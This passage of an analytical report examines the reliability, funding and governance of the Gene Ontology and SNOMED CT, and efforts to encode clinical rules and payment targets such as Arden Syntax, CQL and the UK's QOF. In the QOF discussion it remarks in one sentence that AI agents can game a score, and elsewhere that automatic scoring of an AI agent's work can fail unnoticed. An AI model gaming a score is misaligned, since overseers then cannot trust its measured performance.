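Earlier studies had been more reassuring. According to *A review on Gene Ontology evaluations*, Groß and colleagues found in 2012 that results were surprisingly stable if a closely related term counted as a match. Tomczak and colleagues reply that this study used only two datasets and compared releases at most four years apart. In *A task-based approach for Gene Ontology evaluation* (2013), Clarke, Loguercio and colleagues found that between 2004 and 2012 GO became better at recovering known biology in the areas they tested. That improvement is compatible with large changes in results.

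The largest comparison comes from Jacobson, Sedeño-Cortés and Pavlidis (2018), in *Monitoring changes in the Gene Ontology and their impact on genomic data*. They analysed 2,573 published lists of human genes twice, once with the Gene Ontology release from around the time of publication and once with the release from January 2018. They called a result stable if its two versions were more similar to each other than 95% of unrelated pairs were. Overall, 53% of the results were stable, with 71% stable for lists up to ten years old and 38% for those more than twelve years old.

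This is a low standard, and Jacobson and colleagues admit that an index of 0.01 could be enough to pass. But the Jaccard index also exaggerates the disagreement, because the average number of significant terms per list rose from 21 to 110. Even if all 21 original terms had remained significant, the index would be only 21 ÷ 110, or 0.19. For the influenza list, the maximum was 4 ÷ 112, or 0.04. A low index can therefore mean that the old analysis was incomplete rather than contradicted by the new one.

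The old results seem to have failed mainly by leaving things out. That is still a serious problem for a scientist who abandoned a project because nothing was significant. Using a recent release is therefore important, but Tomczak and colleagues cite research showing that many enrichment programs relied on outdated annotations, which lacked GO's later corrections.

### Wrong annotations and neglected genes

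The number of errors in GO is harder to estimate, because checking an annotation properly means rereading the paper behind it and sometimes repeating the experiment. Counting removed annotations doesn't help much, because curators remove some only to follow changed guidelines, according to *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026*.

In January 2015, 57% of GO annotations for human genes were automatic, a kind biologists generally trust less. Jacobson and colleagues illustrate how unstable these can be with ACTC1, the gene for a protein in heart muscle. During 2007 and 2008, GO repeatedly added and removed an automatic annotation linking ACTC1 to apoptosis, a process in which cells destroy themselves. A reviewed annotation replaced it in June 2008 and lasted until December 2017, when it disappeared too. Analyses of a gene list containing ACTC1 therefore gave slightly different results depending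 on the month.

Experiments offer a partial check on GO as a whole. Proteins that take part in the same process should often interact and so form clusters in a map of protein interactions. *A review on Gene Ontology evaluations* reports that most, but not all, process terms and relations passed this test. A failure could mean that GO is wrong or that the map is incomplete.

The uneven coverage of genes is easier to measure. Tomczak and colleagues excluded automatic annotations and annotations for location, and found that 16% of human protein-coding genes had 58% of the remaining annotations in 2015. About a third of the genes had none of these. Coverage has improved since then, but the most annotated genes tend to stay the same. Jacobson and colleagues ranked human genes by their number of annotations at the earliest and latest dates in their data, and the correlation between the two rankings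 was 0.52.

The imbalance partly sustains itself. An enrichment analysis highlights functions with many annotated genes, researchers choose familiar genes from the results for their next experiments, and curators then annotate those genes further. Useful but little-studied genes can go unnoticed. Tomczak and colleagues describe a set of 11 genes that can reveal sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, two to five days before doctors diagnose it. Seven of the 11 had fewer than ten papers each in a major gene database, compared with more than 7,700 for TP53, a famous cancer gene.

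### Which uses can tolerate errors

A missing is-a relation makes no difference to a doctor who opens a patient's record and reads "osteoarthritis of knee". A count of everyone with any kind of arthritis is also fairly safe, because most conditions are linked to a broad concept by several chains of is-a relations. Del-Pinto and colleagues point out that an inexact code is acceptable for such a count, but a hospital department looking for patients with one subtype of rheumatoid arthritis needs an exact one.

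Enrichment analysis can tolerate scattered wrong annotations, since one or two genes rarely decide whether a term is significant. Biologists also tend to treat the results as suggestions and test the interesting ones in the laboratory. The method works much less well when a whole subject is missing, as with interferon before 2012, because that subject can't appear in the results for biologists to test.

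The same is true of SNOMED CT when software acts on the hierarchy without anyone checking. A nurse will notice an unneeded stroke alert and may complain, but if one kind of stroke is missing from the hierarchy, no alert appears for those patients and the staff have no reason to suspect a fault. An automatic score for an AI agent's work could fail unnoticed in the same way. Drug safety studies are vulnerable too, because the patients a search misses are not a random sample, and in the knee example they all had the same disease.

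Comparisons over time need particular care. If editors add the knee relation between two annual counts, the count of patients with knee arthritis could rise fourteenfold even if no more patients have the disease. Hao and colleagues recommend using a single release where possible, and otherwise recording which releases a study used and testing whether the choice affects the result. They also suggest checking the list of codes behind a search. A rheumatologist who read the list for "arthritis of knee" would probably quickly notice that osteoarthritis was missing.

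## Whether the success depends on steady money and shared control

Both resources need money to pay the people who correct errors like these, and a way to decide which errors to correct first. SNOMED International spent about $13.8 million in 2023, and GO's core grant is roughly $2 million a year. Those are small sums for resources used worldwide, but both organisations have recently had reason to worry about their funding.

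### Who pays for SNOMED CT and who controls it

SNOMED International had 48 members in 2023 and an income of $13.2 million. Its income fell by 6% from the year before, even though six countries joined during the year. It spent $9.4 million on its products and services and $4.4 million on administration. After interest and tax, it lost $470,000, compared with a surplus of $1.9 million in 2022.

SNOMED International bases its fees on the World Bank's figures for gross national income. A new member pays its first annual fee plus a joining fee of the same size, according to the organisation's *How do I become a member of IHTSDO* (IHTSDO is its legal name). Its *2025 Membership Joining Fee* lists joining fees of $580 for Burundi, $321,967 for Brazil and $2.54 million for China. The fee listed for Costa Rica, which SNOMED International (2026) welcomed as a member in July, was $12,721. At that rate,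 the two fees together would have cost Costa Rica about $25,000 in its first year.

In return, every hospital, company and university in the country can use SNOMED CT. In countries that haven't joined, SNOMED International charges each hospital up to $1,954 a year, though hospitals in the poorest countries pay nothing. NLM, which distributes SNOMED CT in the United States, says these charges keep members from subsidising non-members.

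Each member of SNOMED International appoints a representative to the General Assembly, the organisation's highest authority, which approves the annual work plan. A Management Board of non-executive directors, who can serve for at most six years, has legal responsibility for the organisation. The Member Forum gives advice and helps countries coordinate. Medical questions mostly go to separate advisory and clinical groups. SNOMED International reports that at the April 2026 meetings these groups worked on subjects such as laboratory medicine and mental health, while the governing bodies discussed the organisation's sustainability.

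Members can leave, as Brazil evidently did. SNOMED International (2018) announced Brazil as its 33rd member, but Brazil was missing from the 2023 list and had a joining fee on the 2025 one. Poland also left, and returned in 2023. Losing a member with a very large economy would be more serious. The fee quoted for China is nearly a fifth of SNOMED International's 2023 income, and the United States, a member with a larger economy, presumably pays more.

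SNOMED International's *2025 Annual Work Plan* includes a discussion paper on making SNOMED CT an open standard, which anyone could copy and use freely, and how that would affect the business model. A free SNOMED CT would probably spread faster, but a government could then stop paying and lose only its say in how the organisation is run.

### Who pays for the Gene Ontology

GO is free, so it depends on grants. Its core funding comes from the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and a second NIH institute pays a share. HigherGov's *U24HG012212*, a federal spending page named after the grant, lists a total commitment of $9.5 million by May 2025. The grant supports GO work at eight institutions, according to the mouse database MGI.

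Many of the curators who write annotations work for databases on particular species, which have their own grants. NHGRI's *Genomic Community Resources U24 Program* (2025) lists what the institute gave each database.

| Recipient | 2022 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GO core | $2.19 million | $1.88 million |
| Mouse Genome Database | $2.93 million | $2.49 million |
| FlyBase (fruit fly) | $2.61 million | $2.13 million |
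| ZFIN (zebrafish) | $2.11 million | $1.72 million |
| WormBase (nematode worms) | $1.76 million | $1.44 million |
| Yeast database | $1.59 million | $1.30 million |

The five species databases together received $9.1 million in 2024, nearly five times as much as the GO core and 17% less than in 2022. They do far more than annotate genes with GO terms, so only part of this money is for GO. But if the funding stopped, GO would lose many of the people who read papers for it.

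Some contributors have other sources of income. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* lists funders including the Wellcome Trust, which supports PomBase, and the Swiss government, which helps fund the protein database UniProt. TAIR, a database on the plant Arabidopsis, relies on subscriptions from universities, companies and individuals.

Anyone can propose or dispute a GO term in the project's public issue tracker, where editors and curators discuss it in writing. Harder questions, especially those that affect several databases, go to the consortium's calls and meetings. GO has no assembly of governments, and an outside biologist can influence a decision without belonging to a member organisation, although people with grants to do the work presumably have more influence over what gets done.

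### What happened to the money in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 the US government cancelled more than $2 billion in funding to Harvard University, including the grant for FlyBase. The Transmitter's *Fly database secures funding for another year, but future remains in flux* reports that NHGRI had supported FlyBase since 1992 and renewed the grant in 2024 until January 2029. The grant was worth more than $2 million a year and also paid for teams at Indiana University and the University of Cambridge. Harvard covered its own team's salaries for a few months, then laid off all eight people, four of whom worked part-time, according to FlyBase.

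The American teams raised about $150,000. Together with money raised in Britain, this was enough to keep the remaining staff for at least a year. In September 2025 a judge ruled that cancelling Harvard's funding was unconstitutional, and the university got most of it back. At the time of The Transmitter's report, FlyBase's lead investigator at Harvard had heard nothing about the FlyBase grant.

In July 2026 the Cambridge curators still had no NIH money for most of their work. FlyBase asked laboratories to contribute $250 a year for each fly researcher, and warned that it would otherwise "become frozen in its current state". At that rate, replacing a $2 million grant would take contributions for 8,000 researchers. British grants continued to support Cambridge's GO annotation, so that work was better protected than the rest of FlyBase.

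The cut is the closest thing to an experiment on whether curated knowledge needs steady money. It didn't destroy anything already in FlyBase or GO, and GO kept publishing releases, but it removed some of the capacity to add and correct entries. A frozen database can remain useful for years, but an analysis with old annotations can miss a whole subject, as the influenza studies did before 2012. Users might not notice the decline for some time.

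It would also be hard to reverse. In *Sustainability during instability*, Imker (2025) used interviews and documents to study nine long-lived biological databases. Their staff expected to lose expertise for good, and some were already diverting effort from the databases to fundraising. FlyBase plans to join the Alliance of Genome Resources, a shared platform for several species databases, by 2028. The move should eventually save money, but FlyBase needs curators to complete it.

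Kim (2026), in *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show*, reports that NIH's total budget has changed little, but that this hides deeper disruption. The Senate has since proposed a $500 million increase, according to AIBS's *Latest Public Policy Report* (2026). But the money available for databases has been falling. The awards NHGRI listed for genomic resources fell from $74.1 million in 2022 to $68.6 million in 2024, and it now expects to spend up to $65 million a year. NIH's data science office, ODSS, gave NHGRI $926,502 in 2025, down from about $2 million a year.

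GO's core grant runs only until 31 March 2027. The consortium can apply to NHGRI's new programme, which allows five-year awards and renewals, but five years is a short time for a resource whose identifiers should last forever. Global Biodata Coalition's *Safeguarding Global Biodata Resources in a Challenging Funding Landscape* describes the wider weakness that biological databases worldwide depend heavily on a few large funders.

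### What a paper or a concept costs

The best-known estimate of the cost of curation comes from Peter Karp, who runs EcoCyc, a database on the bacterium *E. coli*. In 2016 he calculated that curating one paper for EcoCyc had cost $219 on average over five years. This was 0.088% of the cost of the research behind the paper, which implies that the research cost about $250,000.

Similar estimates for GO and SNOMED CT are much rougher. GO's curators drew new annotations from about 15,000 papers in three years, or about 5,000 a year. SNOMED CT's editors added or changed 19,191 concepts in 2023.

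| Estimate | Calculation | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GO, per paper, core award only | $1.88 million ÷ 5,000 | $380 |
| GO, per paper, core award and five species databases | $10.96 million ÷ 5,000 | $2,200 |
| SNOMED CT, per concept added or changed | $13.8 million ÷ 19,191 | $720 |
| SNOMED CT, per active concept per year | $13.8 million ÷ 364,488 | $38 |
| GO, per term per year, core award only | $1.88 million ÷ 39,906 | $47 |

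The first GO figure leaves out most of the curators' salaries. The second includes everything else the species databases do, such as recording mutants and running websites, but leaves out UniProt and the groups with European funding, who also read some of the 5,000 papers. The GO work alone probably costs several hundred dollars a paper. If Karp's figure is typical, even $2,200 would be less than 1% of the cost of the research.

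The SNOMED CT figures are the organisation's entire spending, including training and conferences, divided by the amount of editing it did. They leave out national agencies' spending on translations and extensions, and the work behind donations such as Kaiser Permanente's. A change to a concept may also be anything from a corrected spelling to a new definition that took specialists months to agree on.

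All these figures describe mature projects that already have rules, software and trained staff, so the first few thousand concepts of a new ontology would cost more. Still, the estimates suggest that these projects struggle for money mainly because so many people benefit that no single user has much reason to pay. SNOMED International deals with this by charging whole countries, and GO by relying on a funder that also pays for much of its users' research.

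### Projects with money and few users

Money and shared control were not enough to keep caBIG going, the US National Cancer Institute's network for sharing cancer data. It began in 2004, required software to describe data with shared vocabularies, and gave people from dozens of cancer centres places in its working groups. By 2011 the institute had spent about $350 million on it, enough to run SNOMED International for 25 years.

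A review for the institute that year found that most of the tools had too little impact to justify their cost. It also concluded that the programme had based its goals on advances in technology when it should have based them on scientific and clinical needs. The institute soon wound caBIG down. But the NCI Thesaurus, the cancer vocabulary that caBIG used, has continued because the institute and other agencies needed it for their own work.

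Most of caBIG's money went on software, so GALEN is a closer comparison in some ways. European research programmes funded GALEN during the 1990s, and its logic could express more than SNOMED CT's. France used it to help build a classification of medical procedures, but it never became a common vocabulary for patient records, and development faded once the grants ended. The loss of funding could reasonably explain GALEN's failure, but few hospitals depended on it, so few people had a reason to keep paying.

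Paying for SNOMED CT doesn't guarantee much use of it either. Portugal renewed its membership for 2023 and 2024 through a project that the European Union helped fund. The *Report on the SNOMED International membership management* (Serviços Partilhados do Ministério da Saúde, 2025) counts 4,185 terms translated into Portuguese during those two years, in addition to the 3,477 already translated when the project started. If no term appears in both counts, the total is about 2% of SNOMED CT's concepts. Portugal may need only a small part of the terminology, but it clearly had more work to do after paying the membership fee.

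Shared control isn't strictly necessary for survival. The College of American Pathologists owned SNOMED and its predecessor for four decades before the nine countries took over in 2007. Johns Hopkins University alone has run OMIM, the catalogue of genetic disorders, for even longer. NHGRI gave OMIM $1.9 million in 2024, nearly the same amount as the GO core received. Shared control probably matters more for spreading a standard between countries. A health ministry would take a risk by building its national records on a vocabulary that a foreign professional body could change or reprice. SNOMED CT's membership has grown sixfold since the countries took control.

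### Whether demand came before the budgets

An alternative to the funding explanation is that people needed shared data first and the budgets followed. GO's history supports this fairly well. FlyBase had NHGRI funding from 1992, years before GO existed, and other species databases were also already paying curators to describe genes. GO gave those curators a common set of terms for that work. Most new terms began as curators' requests, so each of these had at least one user from the start.

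NHGRI's new programme funds only resources with evidence of broad and sustained use, and it pays for their upkeep rather than for new tools. This protects projects like GO, but a new ontology would need another funder while it found its first users.

For SNOMED CT, the order is less clear. Some organisations, such as Kaiser Permanente, wanted such a vocabulary enough to build one themselves. But governments did much to create the demand. In 2003 the United States agreed to pay $32.4 million over five years so that anyone in the country could use SNOMED CT for free. A 2009 law offered doctors and hospitals payments for adopting electronic records, eventually totalling more than $30 billion. From 2014, the software they used had to be able to record patients' problems in SNOMED CT.

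The money spent getting SNOMED CT into American hospitals was more than a thousand times SNOMED International's annual budget, and almost none of it paid for curation. England's health service requires SNOMED CT. South Africa also set its policy before paying a membership fee. It announced in 2024 that SNOMED CT would be among its national health standards and joined SNOMED International in May 2026, according to SNOMED International's *South Africa*.

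GO became the most widely used vocabulary in its field without any such law. The difference may be who benefits from the work. Biologists who annotate genes, or persuade a curator to do it, can use the results in their own research. A doctor who chooses a precise code while a patient waits is mostly helping researchers and managers. A health service that wants precise codes therefore has to require them, pay for them, or make them useful to the doctor too.

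## Whether success with terms extends to procedures and targets

Naming a disease is easier than stating what to do about it. Biology and medicine are fairly good fields for finding out how much easier, because specialists in both have tried to write down pathways, procedures and targets as well as terms, often using the same vocabularies.

### From single annotations to pathways

GO causal activity models (GO-CAMs) are pathway models that link GO annotations together. According to *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2023*, the basic unit is one activity of one gene product, together with where it happens and the larger process it serves. Curators can add the type of cell or tissue. They then connect the units with causal relations to record how one activity affects the next.

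For example, one GO-CAM describes how fruit flies make the amino acid serine. In the standard route, one enzyme converts a product of sugar breakdown into an intermediate, a second adds nitrogen to it, and a third removes a phosphate group to leave serine. Ordinary annotations can list all three enzymes under serine biosynthesis, but not the order in which they work. The GO-CAM records that order, so a biologist can predict that disabling the second enzyme will leave the third without material.

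In July 2025, GO had 1,571 GO-CAM models and over 1.1 million experimental annotations, or about 720 annotations per model. This ratio exaggerates how hard pathways are to write, because annotation began long before GO-CAM, which was still new when *The Gene Ontology Resource* described it in 2018. A fairer comparison counts only what GO added in roughly the three years to July 2025, which was about 138,000 annotations and 1,250 models, or 110 annotations per new model.

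A model also contains many statements. The 81 models for fission yeast include 873 gene products, or nearly eleven per model if none appears twice. If each gene product has a function, a location and a process, a model of that size would have more than thirty statements, not counting causal links. If every new model were that large, curators would have added only about three annotations for every statement in a model.

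Many of GO's pathway models are probably small. *Enrichment on steps, not genes, improves inference of differentially expressed pathways* found only 142 in the July 2022 release with at least three activities and two causal links between them. GO had roughly 320 models a few months later, so more than half may have fallen short of that threshold. The 907 human models of 2025 include just 1,606 different gene products, so either many models are tiny or the same gene products appear in many of them. The total, however, leaves out more than a thousand pathways that were already written by hand for Reactome, a separate database, and that GO is converting to its own format.

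The human models include about 8% of protein-coding genes, whereas 84% have at least one reviewed annotation. The fission yeast models include more, about 17% of the yeast's roughly 5,100 genes. *PomBase in 2026* partly explains the higher share. The yeast's curators had more than 20 years of GO annotation to build on, and had curated 4,804 of 7,035 relevant papers. Researchers in the field now do most of the curation of new papers, so staff can work on older ones.

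So curators can write pathways by hand, though more slowly than single statements, which they need first. Pathways also require facts that annotations don't. PomBase's curators found many steps where biologists know that some protein must carry out the step but not which one. An annotator can ignore such a protein until somebody identifies it, but a pathway has a visible gap until then.

GO-CAMs are still descriptions, however. A model of serine production in flies can be right or wrong about how they make it, but it doesn't require anyone to decide how much they should make. A medical procedure does require decisions about what should happen, and a doctor has to be able to carry it out with the information in the patient's record.

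### Arden Syntax and the curly braces problem

Medical computing specialists met in June 1989 at Arden Homestead, a Columbia University conference centre, to discuss how hospitals could share programs that contain medical expertise. *Issues and Structures for Sharing Medical Knowledge among Decision-Making Systems*, by Clayton, Pryor and colleagues, describes the meeting. Arden Syntax, a language for medical rules that HL7 now maintains, is named after the meeting.

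An author writes each rule as a Medical Logic Module, which covers a single decision. The module has separate slots for the data it needs, the event that starts it, the logic and the action. A new laboratory result might start a module that checks whether the value is dangerous and, if so, alerts a doctor.

The difficulty is in the data slot. Kraus, Toddenroth and colleagues (2020), in *Mapping the Entire Record*, give the example of a rule that reads a patient's glucose measurements and calculates the trend of the latest three. The instruction for getting the measurements is:

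READ {Glucose}

Arden Syntax defines "READ", but each hospital must define whatever is inside the braces, which might be a database query at one hospital and a request to a different program at another. The trend calculation works anywhere, but the rule can't run until somebody at each hospital has connected it to the local records. Specialists call this the curly braces problem.

A shared vocabulary would have solved only part of the problem. Arden Syntax has no built-in vocabulary, so an author can't rely on "Glucose" meaning the same test everywhere. Even with a standard code for glucose, a hospital still has to know where its software stores the result and how to retrieve it. Kraus and colleagues note that vendors rarely give outside programs access to their databases.

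Their own hospital, in Erlangen, Germany, at first had to export text documents from its intensive care software at regular intervals. Another program then extracted the measurements and stored them in a second database. This process was laborious and delayed the data. When a better interface became available in 2017, the staff built a service that gives every rule a copy of all the measurements any rule might need. The copy has the same layout as the tabs on the doctors' screens, so clinicians can understand it. The service had worked in routine care for more than two years.

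Kraus and colleagues expect that other hospitals could adopt the method with moderate effort. The rules are less portable than the method, since a hospital with different tabs would need to rewrite a rule for finding bilirubin under Erlangen's laboratory tab.

HL7 published version 3.0 of Arden Syntax in December 2023, more than 34 years after the meeting. It uses FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), HL7's standard format for exchanging health data, in place of the local queries. Grob, Hauptfeld and Adlassnig write in *Modernizing Clinical Decision Support* that this finally addresses the problem, though they work for a company that sells Arden software. The new version was still a standard for trial use in July 2026, when Laakso announced its latest edition in *STU Publication of Health Level Seven Arden Syntax for Medical Logic Systems*.

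Arden Syntax did find users. *A Comparison of Arden Syntax and Clinical Quality Language as Knowledge Representation* lists implementations in six countries, including Austria, Korea and the United States, and several vendors have built the language into their products. Hospitals could clearly write useful rules for themselves, but sharing the rules, which was the original aim, went much less well. It was difficult even within one American health system. *A study of diverse clinical decision support rule authoring environments* describes 2,300 medication rules there that were specific to the outpatient record system. They would probably have been useful in other settings, but somebody would have had to copy them manually. Most of the organisation's rules also used local dictionaries.

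### Languages for whole guidelines

Arden Syntax suits a single decision, but treating a disease usually takes many decisions over months or years. From the late 1990s, researchers designed languages for whole clinical guidelines, such as Asbru, GLIF and PROforma. *Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines* describes how these languages represent a guideline as a network of tasks, some done in sequence and others in parallel.

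*What Role Can Process Mining Play in Recurrent Clinical Guidelines Issues?* summarises a 2003 comparison of seven languages for representing clinical guidelines, which found that all seven could represent a guideline as a plan of actions over time. But *Improving the Quality and Utility of Electronic Health Record Data through Ontologies* reports "very little practical use" of such languages, including Arden Syntax, and attributes this largely to the gap between the guidelines and the data in patient records.

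It also points to the guidelines themselves. In 2015 an American clearinghouse claimed to have 486 guidelines for hypertension and 517 for heart failure. Some presumably covered different patients or aspects of care, but anyone who wanted to encode the treatment of hypertension would first have had to choose among them. SNOMED CT's editors have an easier job because they can give two meanings of "abdomen" separate concepts, whereas a doctor can't follow two conflicting recommendations for the same patient.

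Some later languages dealt with the data problem. *Retrospective checking of compliance with practice guidelines for acute stroke care* tested one of them, the Guideline Definition Language, whose rules refer to standard descriptions of clinical data rather than to a hospital's own database. The rules work if the hospital's records follow the same descriptions or if somebody converts them.

### Shared rules in Clinical Quality Language

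HL7's Clinical Quality Language (CQL) is the main current attempt in the United States. It began partly as a way to measure the quality of care, so it connects well to standard vocabularies and data. A CQL rule can refer to a value set, a list of codes that count as having a condition, and those codes can come from SNOMED CT. CQL can also read FHIR data. It cannot send an alert or state which event should start a rule, so other software has to do both.

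The ontology languages of the earlier sections were less suitable for this work. A network of English practices that monitors disease had been using OWL to define the patient groups it studied. *Phenotype execution and modeling architecture to support disease surveillance* reports that the network's researchers found clinical logic hard to express in OWL and planned to move to CQL, though they still expected to use SNOMED CT's hierarchy to find all the relevant codes.

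CQL rules can work at more than one site. *Implementing Taiwan National Health Insurance Quality Indicators as Clinical Quality Language* (Chen, Pei and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that used one definition of a blood-clotting event at three sites. At two sites, it identified every patient with the event and no others. At the third, it identified 84% of the patients with the event, and 95% of the patients it selected were correct.

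Getting hospitals to use shared rules has been harder. In 2016 the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) began funding CDS Connect, a free public collection of rules with a tool for writing more. Dhopeshwarkar, Freij and colleagues evaluated it in *Lessons Learned from a National Initiative Promoting Publicly Available Standards-Based Clinical Decision* (2023). Of 42 survey respondents who had used the collection, 37 agreed that it was valuable, but only seven had downloaded and adapted a rule intending to put it into use. Only 79 of the 713 people invited had answered the survey, and they already knew the project, so the share of American hospitals adapting its rules must have been far smaller.

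Most record systems could not import or run CQL. Even two systems with the same FHIR service could return different data for the same request, so the hospital and its software vendor had to match the rule's data to the vendor's own codes and then maintain the connection. This is much the same as the curly braces problem. Dhopeshwarkar and colleagues also found that the guidelines often weren't precise enough for a computer, and that users wanted to know who had translated them and whether the original experts agreed with the translation.

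The rules needed upkeep as well. AHRQ's *CDS Connect* (2024) describes a yearly review against new medical evidence, in which the contractor updated eight implementation guides and their rules. The authoring tool gained 172 accounts that year, 45% of them for university courses. AHRQ's funding ended in August 2024, and the collection and authoring tool went offline in April 2025, according to AHRQ's *Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Connect*. HL7 is now developing a community edition.

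CDS Connect cost $15.9 million over eight years, or about $2 million a year. GO's core grant is about the same size. The comparison is rough, because GO could also rely on curators paid by other databases, and CDS Connect was partly a prototype. But a biologist can use a GO term as soon as they download it, whereas every hospital that adopted a CDS Connect rule had to pay for more work.

### One rule, word by word

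Taiwan's national health insurer measures how often patients receive overlapping supplies of the same kind of drug. This could mean a wasted prescription or a dangerous double dose. But a patient with a long-term illness may reasonably collect a refill a few days early, so the insurer makes an exception. In plain words, the exception is:

*Do not count an overlap if a chronic prescription for at least 21 days was refilled within the 10 days before the earlier supply ran out.*

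This comes from a payer's quality measure and was written for use with claims data, so it should be easier to encode than most advice to doctors. A first attempt might be:

Exempt the overlap if

- both prescriptions are for drugs in the same class, and
- the prescription is chronic, and
- days supplied ≥ 21, and
- 0 ≤ run-out date − refill date ≤ 10.

Chen and colleagues used the World Health Organization's ATC codes, which classify drugs. The codes define some of the meaning, but the author must still decide much of it.

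| Words in the rule | What the codes settle | What somebody still has to decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overlap (of the same kind of drug) | Which drugs are in a class, such as A10 for diabetes | Whether metformin and insulin count as an overlap, since both are in A10 but doctors often combine them deliberately |
| Chronic prescription | Nothing | Whether this means an official type of prescription or any drug for a lasting illness |
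| For at least 21 days | Nothing | Whether the earlier prescription, the refill or both must be this long |
| Refilled | Which drug the patient received | Whether a different drug in the class, or one from another hospital, counts as a refill |
| Within the 10 days before | Nothing | Whether to count the day of the refill |
| Ran out | Nothing | Whether to assume that the patient took every dose on time |
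| Do not count | Nothing | Whether to ignore only the overlapping days or the whole prescription |

The insurer's full specification may answer several of these questions, but an author won't find the answers in a list of drugs.

Even the apparently exact number of days can be counted in two ways. Suppose a 28-day supply covers 1 to 28 March and the patient collects the next one on 18 March. Subtracting the dates gives an overlap of 10 days, which the rule above exempts. But if the new supply also starts on the 18th, the patient has a double supply on 11 days, and a programmer who counted those days would not exempt the overlap.

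Chen and colleagues' first version left out the exception. They discovered this during testing, added it, and checked it on 136 groups of invented patients. They wrote 39 of the insurer's quality indicators in CQL, and all of them ran correctly on invented data. Only 20 could run on the real records, because the other 19 needed information missing from the hospitals' export, such as diagnoses, laboratory results or operations.

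For those 20, a separate program in another language gave identical totals for 88 patients. The match is good evidence that the code did what its authors intended, but not that they understood the insurer correctly, because both programs used the same interpretation. Chen and colleagues also had to change some official definitions to fit the data, so they don't present their results as official rates.

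*Enhancing narrative clinical guidance with computer-readable artifacts* describes further problems in turning World Health Organization recommendations into computable form. One entry was "hypertension", with the answers yes and no. A "yes" might mean an existing diagnosis, something the patient reports, or a high blood pressure reading that day, and these could call for different actions. The team concluded that it couldn't choose a code well without knowing how health workers would enter the answer and how the guideline would use it.

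An imperfect rule can still be useful if a person reviews its output. Chen and colleagues cite a three-month study, covering 178,300 prescriptions, of a Taiwanese system that warns doctors about possible duplicate drugs. The system flagged 5.8% of the prescriptions it could check, and doctors decided what to do with the flagged orders. They cancelled 42% and kept the rest, perhaps because the duplication was deliberate or because they ignored the warning.

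### Paying general practices by coded targets

A health service can set a target without specifying most of the procedure for reaching it. For example, it can pay according to the share of patients whose high blood pressure is under control, and leave the treatment to the doctor. The United Kingdom did this on a very large scale in 2004 with the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF), which pays general practices based on rules run over their coded records.

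The codes first put patients on a register for each condition, such as stroke. *Are different groups of patients with stroke more likely to be excluded* describes how practices earn money for keeping the register, recording facts such as smoking and blood pressure, and reaching treatment targets. A practice earns more points for a target as the share of its patients who meet it rises, up to a limit.

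The early QOF had 1,050 points, 550 of them for clinical care. From 2005/6 a point was worth £124.60 to a typical practice of 5,500 patients, so a perfect score would have earned it about £131,000. The scheme cost an estimated £1.8 billion a year, and in the first year it provided about a quarter of a typical GP partner's pay, according to *"Mind the gap!" Evaluation of the performance gap attributable to exception reporting*.

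Unlike the CDS Connect rules, these ran almost everywhere. *Practice size, caseload, deprivation and quality of care of patients* analysed results from 8,970 practices with 55.5 million patients. A single national payer had set the rules and tied a great deal of money to them, so practices and their software suppliers had good reason to produce the right data. Rules can therefore be connected to local records if someone pays enough, but deciding what should count as success was a separate problem.

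### Patients who do not count

A practice can't control everything that affects its score, because some patients already take as much medication as they can tolerate and some refuse treatment. The QOF lets practices leave such patients out of the calculation through exception reporting. Permitted reasons also include terminal illness and failure to attend after three invitations.

Suppose a practice has 100 patients with high blood pressure and 70 have reached the target. Its score is 70%. If it excludes ten of the others, the calculation becomes:

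70 ÷ (100 − 10) = 78%

The calculation gives 78% whatever the reason for leaving out those ten patients. That is the fairer figure if they are dying or already on the highest dose they can bear, but it overstates how well the practice did if they are patients it found troublesome to treat. A vocabulary can supply a code for "on maximum tolerated treatment", but the doctor has to judge what a patient can tolerate, and the same doctor gains from that judgment.

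*Does the quality and outcomes framework reduce psychiatric admissions* accepts that exceptions can reflect either good clinical judgement or gaming. Another argument for exceptions is that, without them, practices would have a reason to prefer healthy patients who reach the targets easily. *The equity dimension in evaluations of the quality and outcomes framework* notes that exception reporting was meant to counter this.

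The critics have some evidence too. *The impact of primary care funding on health inequalities*, a review of earlier reviews, reports that several found gaming. Patients who were older, poorer or had several illnesses were slightly more likely to be excluded, and excluded patients were more likely to die in the following year. The deaths are weak evidence of gaming, because terminal illness is a legitimate reason for exclusion. Older and sicker patients are also more likely to have reached the limit of the treatment they can tolerate. The difference for poorer patients is more troubling, though it could partly reflect worse health or missed invitations.

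Most practices excluded too few patients to have gained much this way. The median exclusion rate was below 6% after the first year. Even if none of the exclusions were justified, excluding six patients in the example above would raise the score from 70% to about 74%. Some measures had higher rates, and *The Influence of Primary Care Quality on Hospital Admissions* reports that a typical practice excluded about 8% of eligible patients from the annual dementia review.

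Local health authorities were supposed to check practices with unusual exclusion rates, but *Incentivised chronic disease management and the inverse equity hypothesis* describes the inspections as incomplete and of unknown effectiveness. Researchers often avoid the problem by putting the excluded patients back into the calculation, as *Effect of social deprivation on blood pressure monitoring and control in England* does. This is sensible for studying the health of a whole population, but it would be an unfair way to pay an individual practice.

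A badly designed target can also cause trouble even when nobody games it. One mental health measure rewarded practices for following up patients who had missed their annual review. A practice that reviewed everyone had nobody to follow up, so it couldn't score on that measure.

### Whether the targets improved care

On a favourable reading, the QOF got thousands of practices to do useful, routine things more consistently. Care improved for the conditions in the contract, and *Incentivised chronic disease management and the inverse equity hypothesis* reports small improvements in quality from schemes of this kind, which can matter when they apply to millions of people. Doctors also kept the right to make exceptions.

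According to the scheme's critics, practices mostly improved the care it paid for. *"Mind the gap!"* cites evidence that quality did not rise in areas outside the contract. Doctors also had a reason to give unsuitable treatment to reach a target, such as another blood pressure drug for a frail patient who was already dizzy. AI agents can game a score too, but a GP at least knows the patient and has professional duties that don't depend on the points.

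The evidence that the measured care improved modestly is stronger than the evidence of widespread cheating. The evidence is much weaker on whether the scheme was worth £1.8 billion a year, since the same money might have paid for more doctors or longer appointments. Scotland ended its version in April 2016, but the rest of the United Kingdom kept the scheme then.

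## Whether a curated ontology can train and judge AI models

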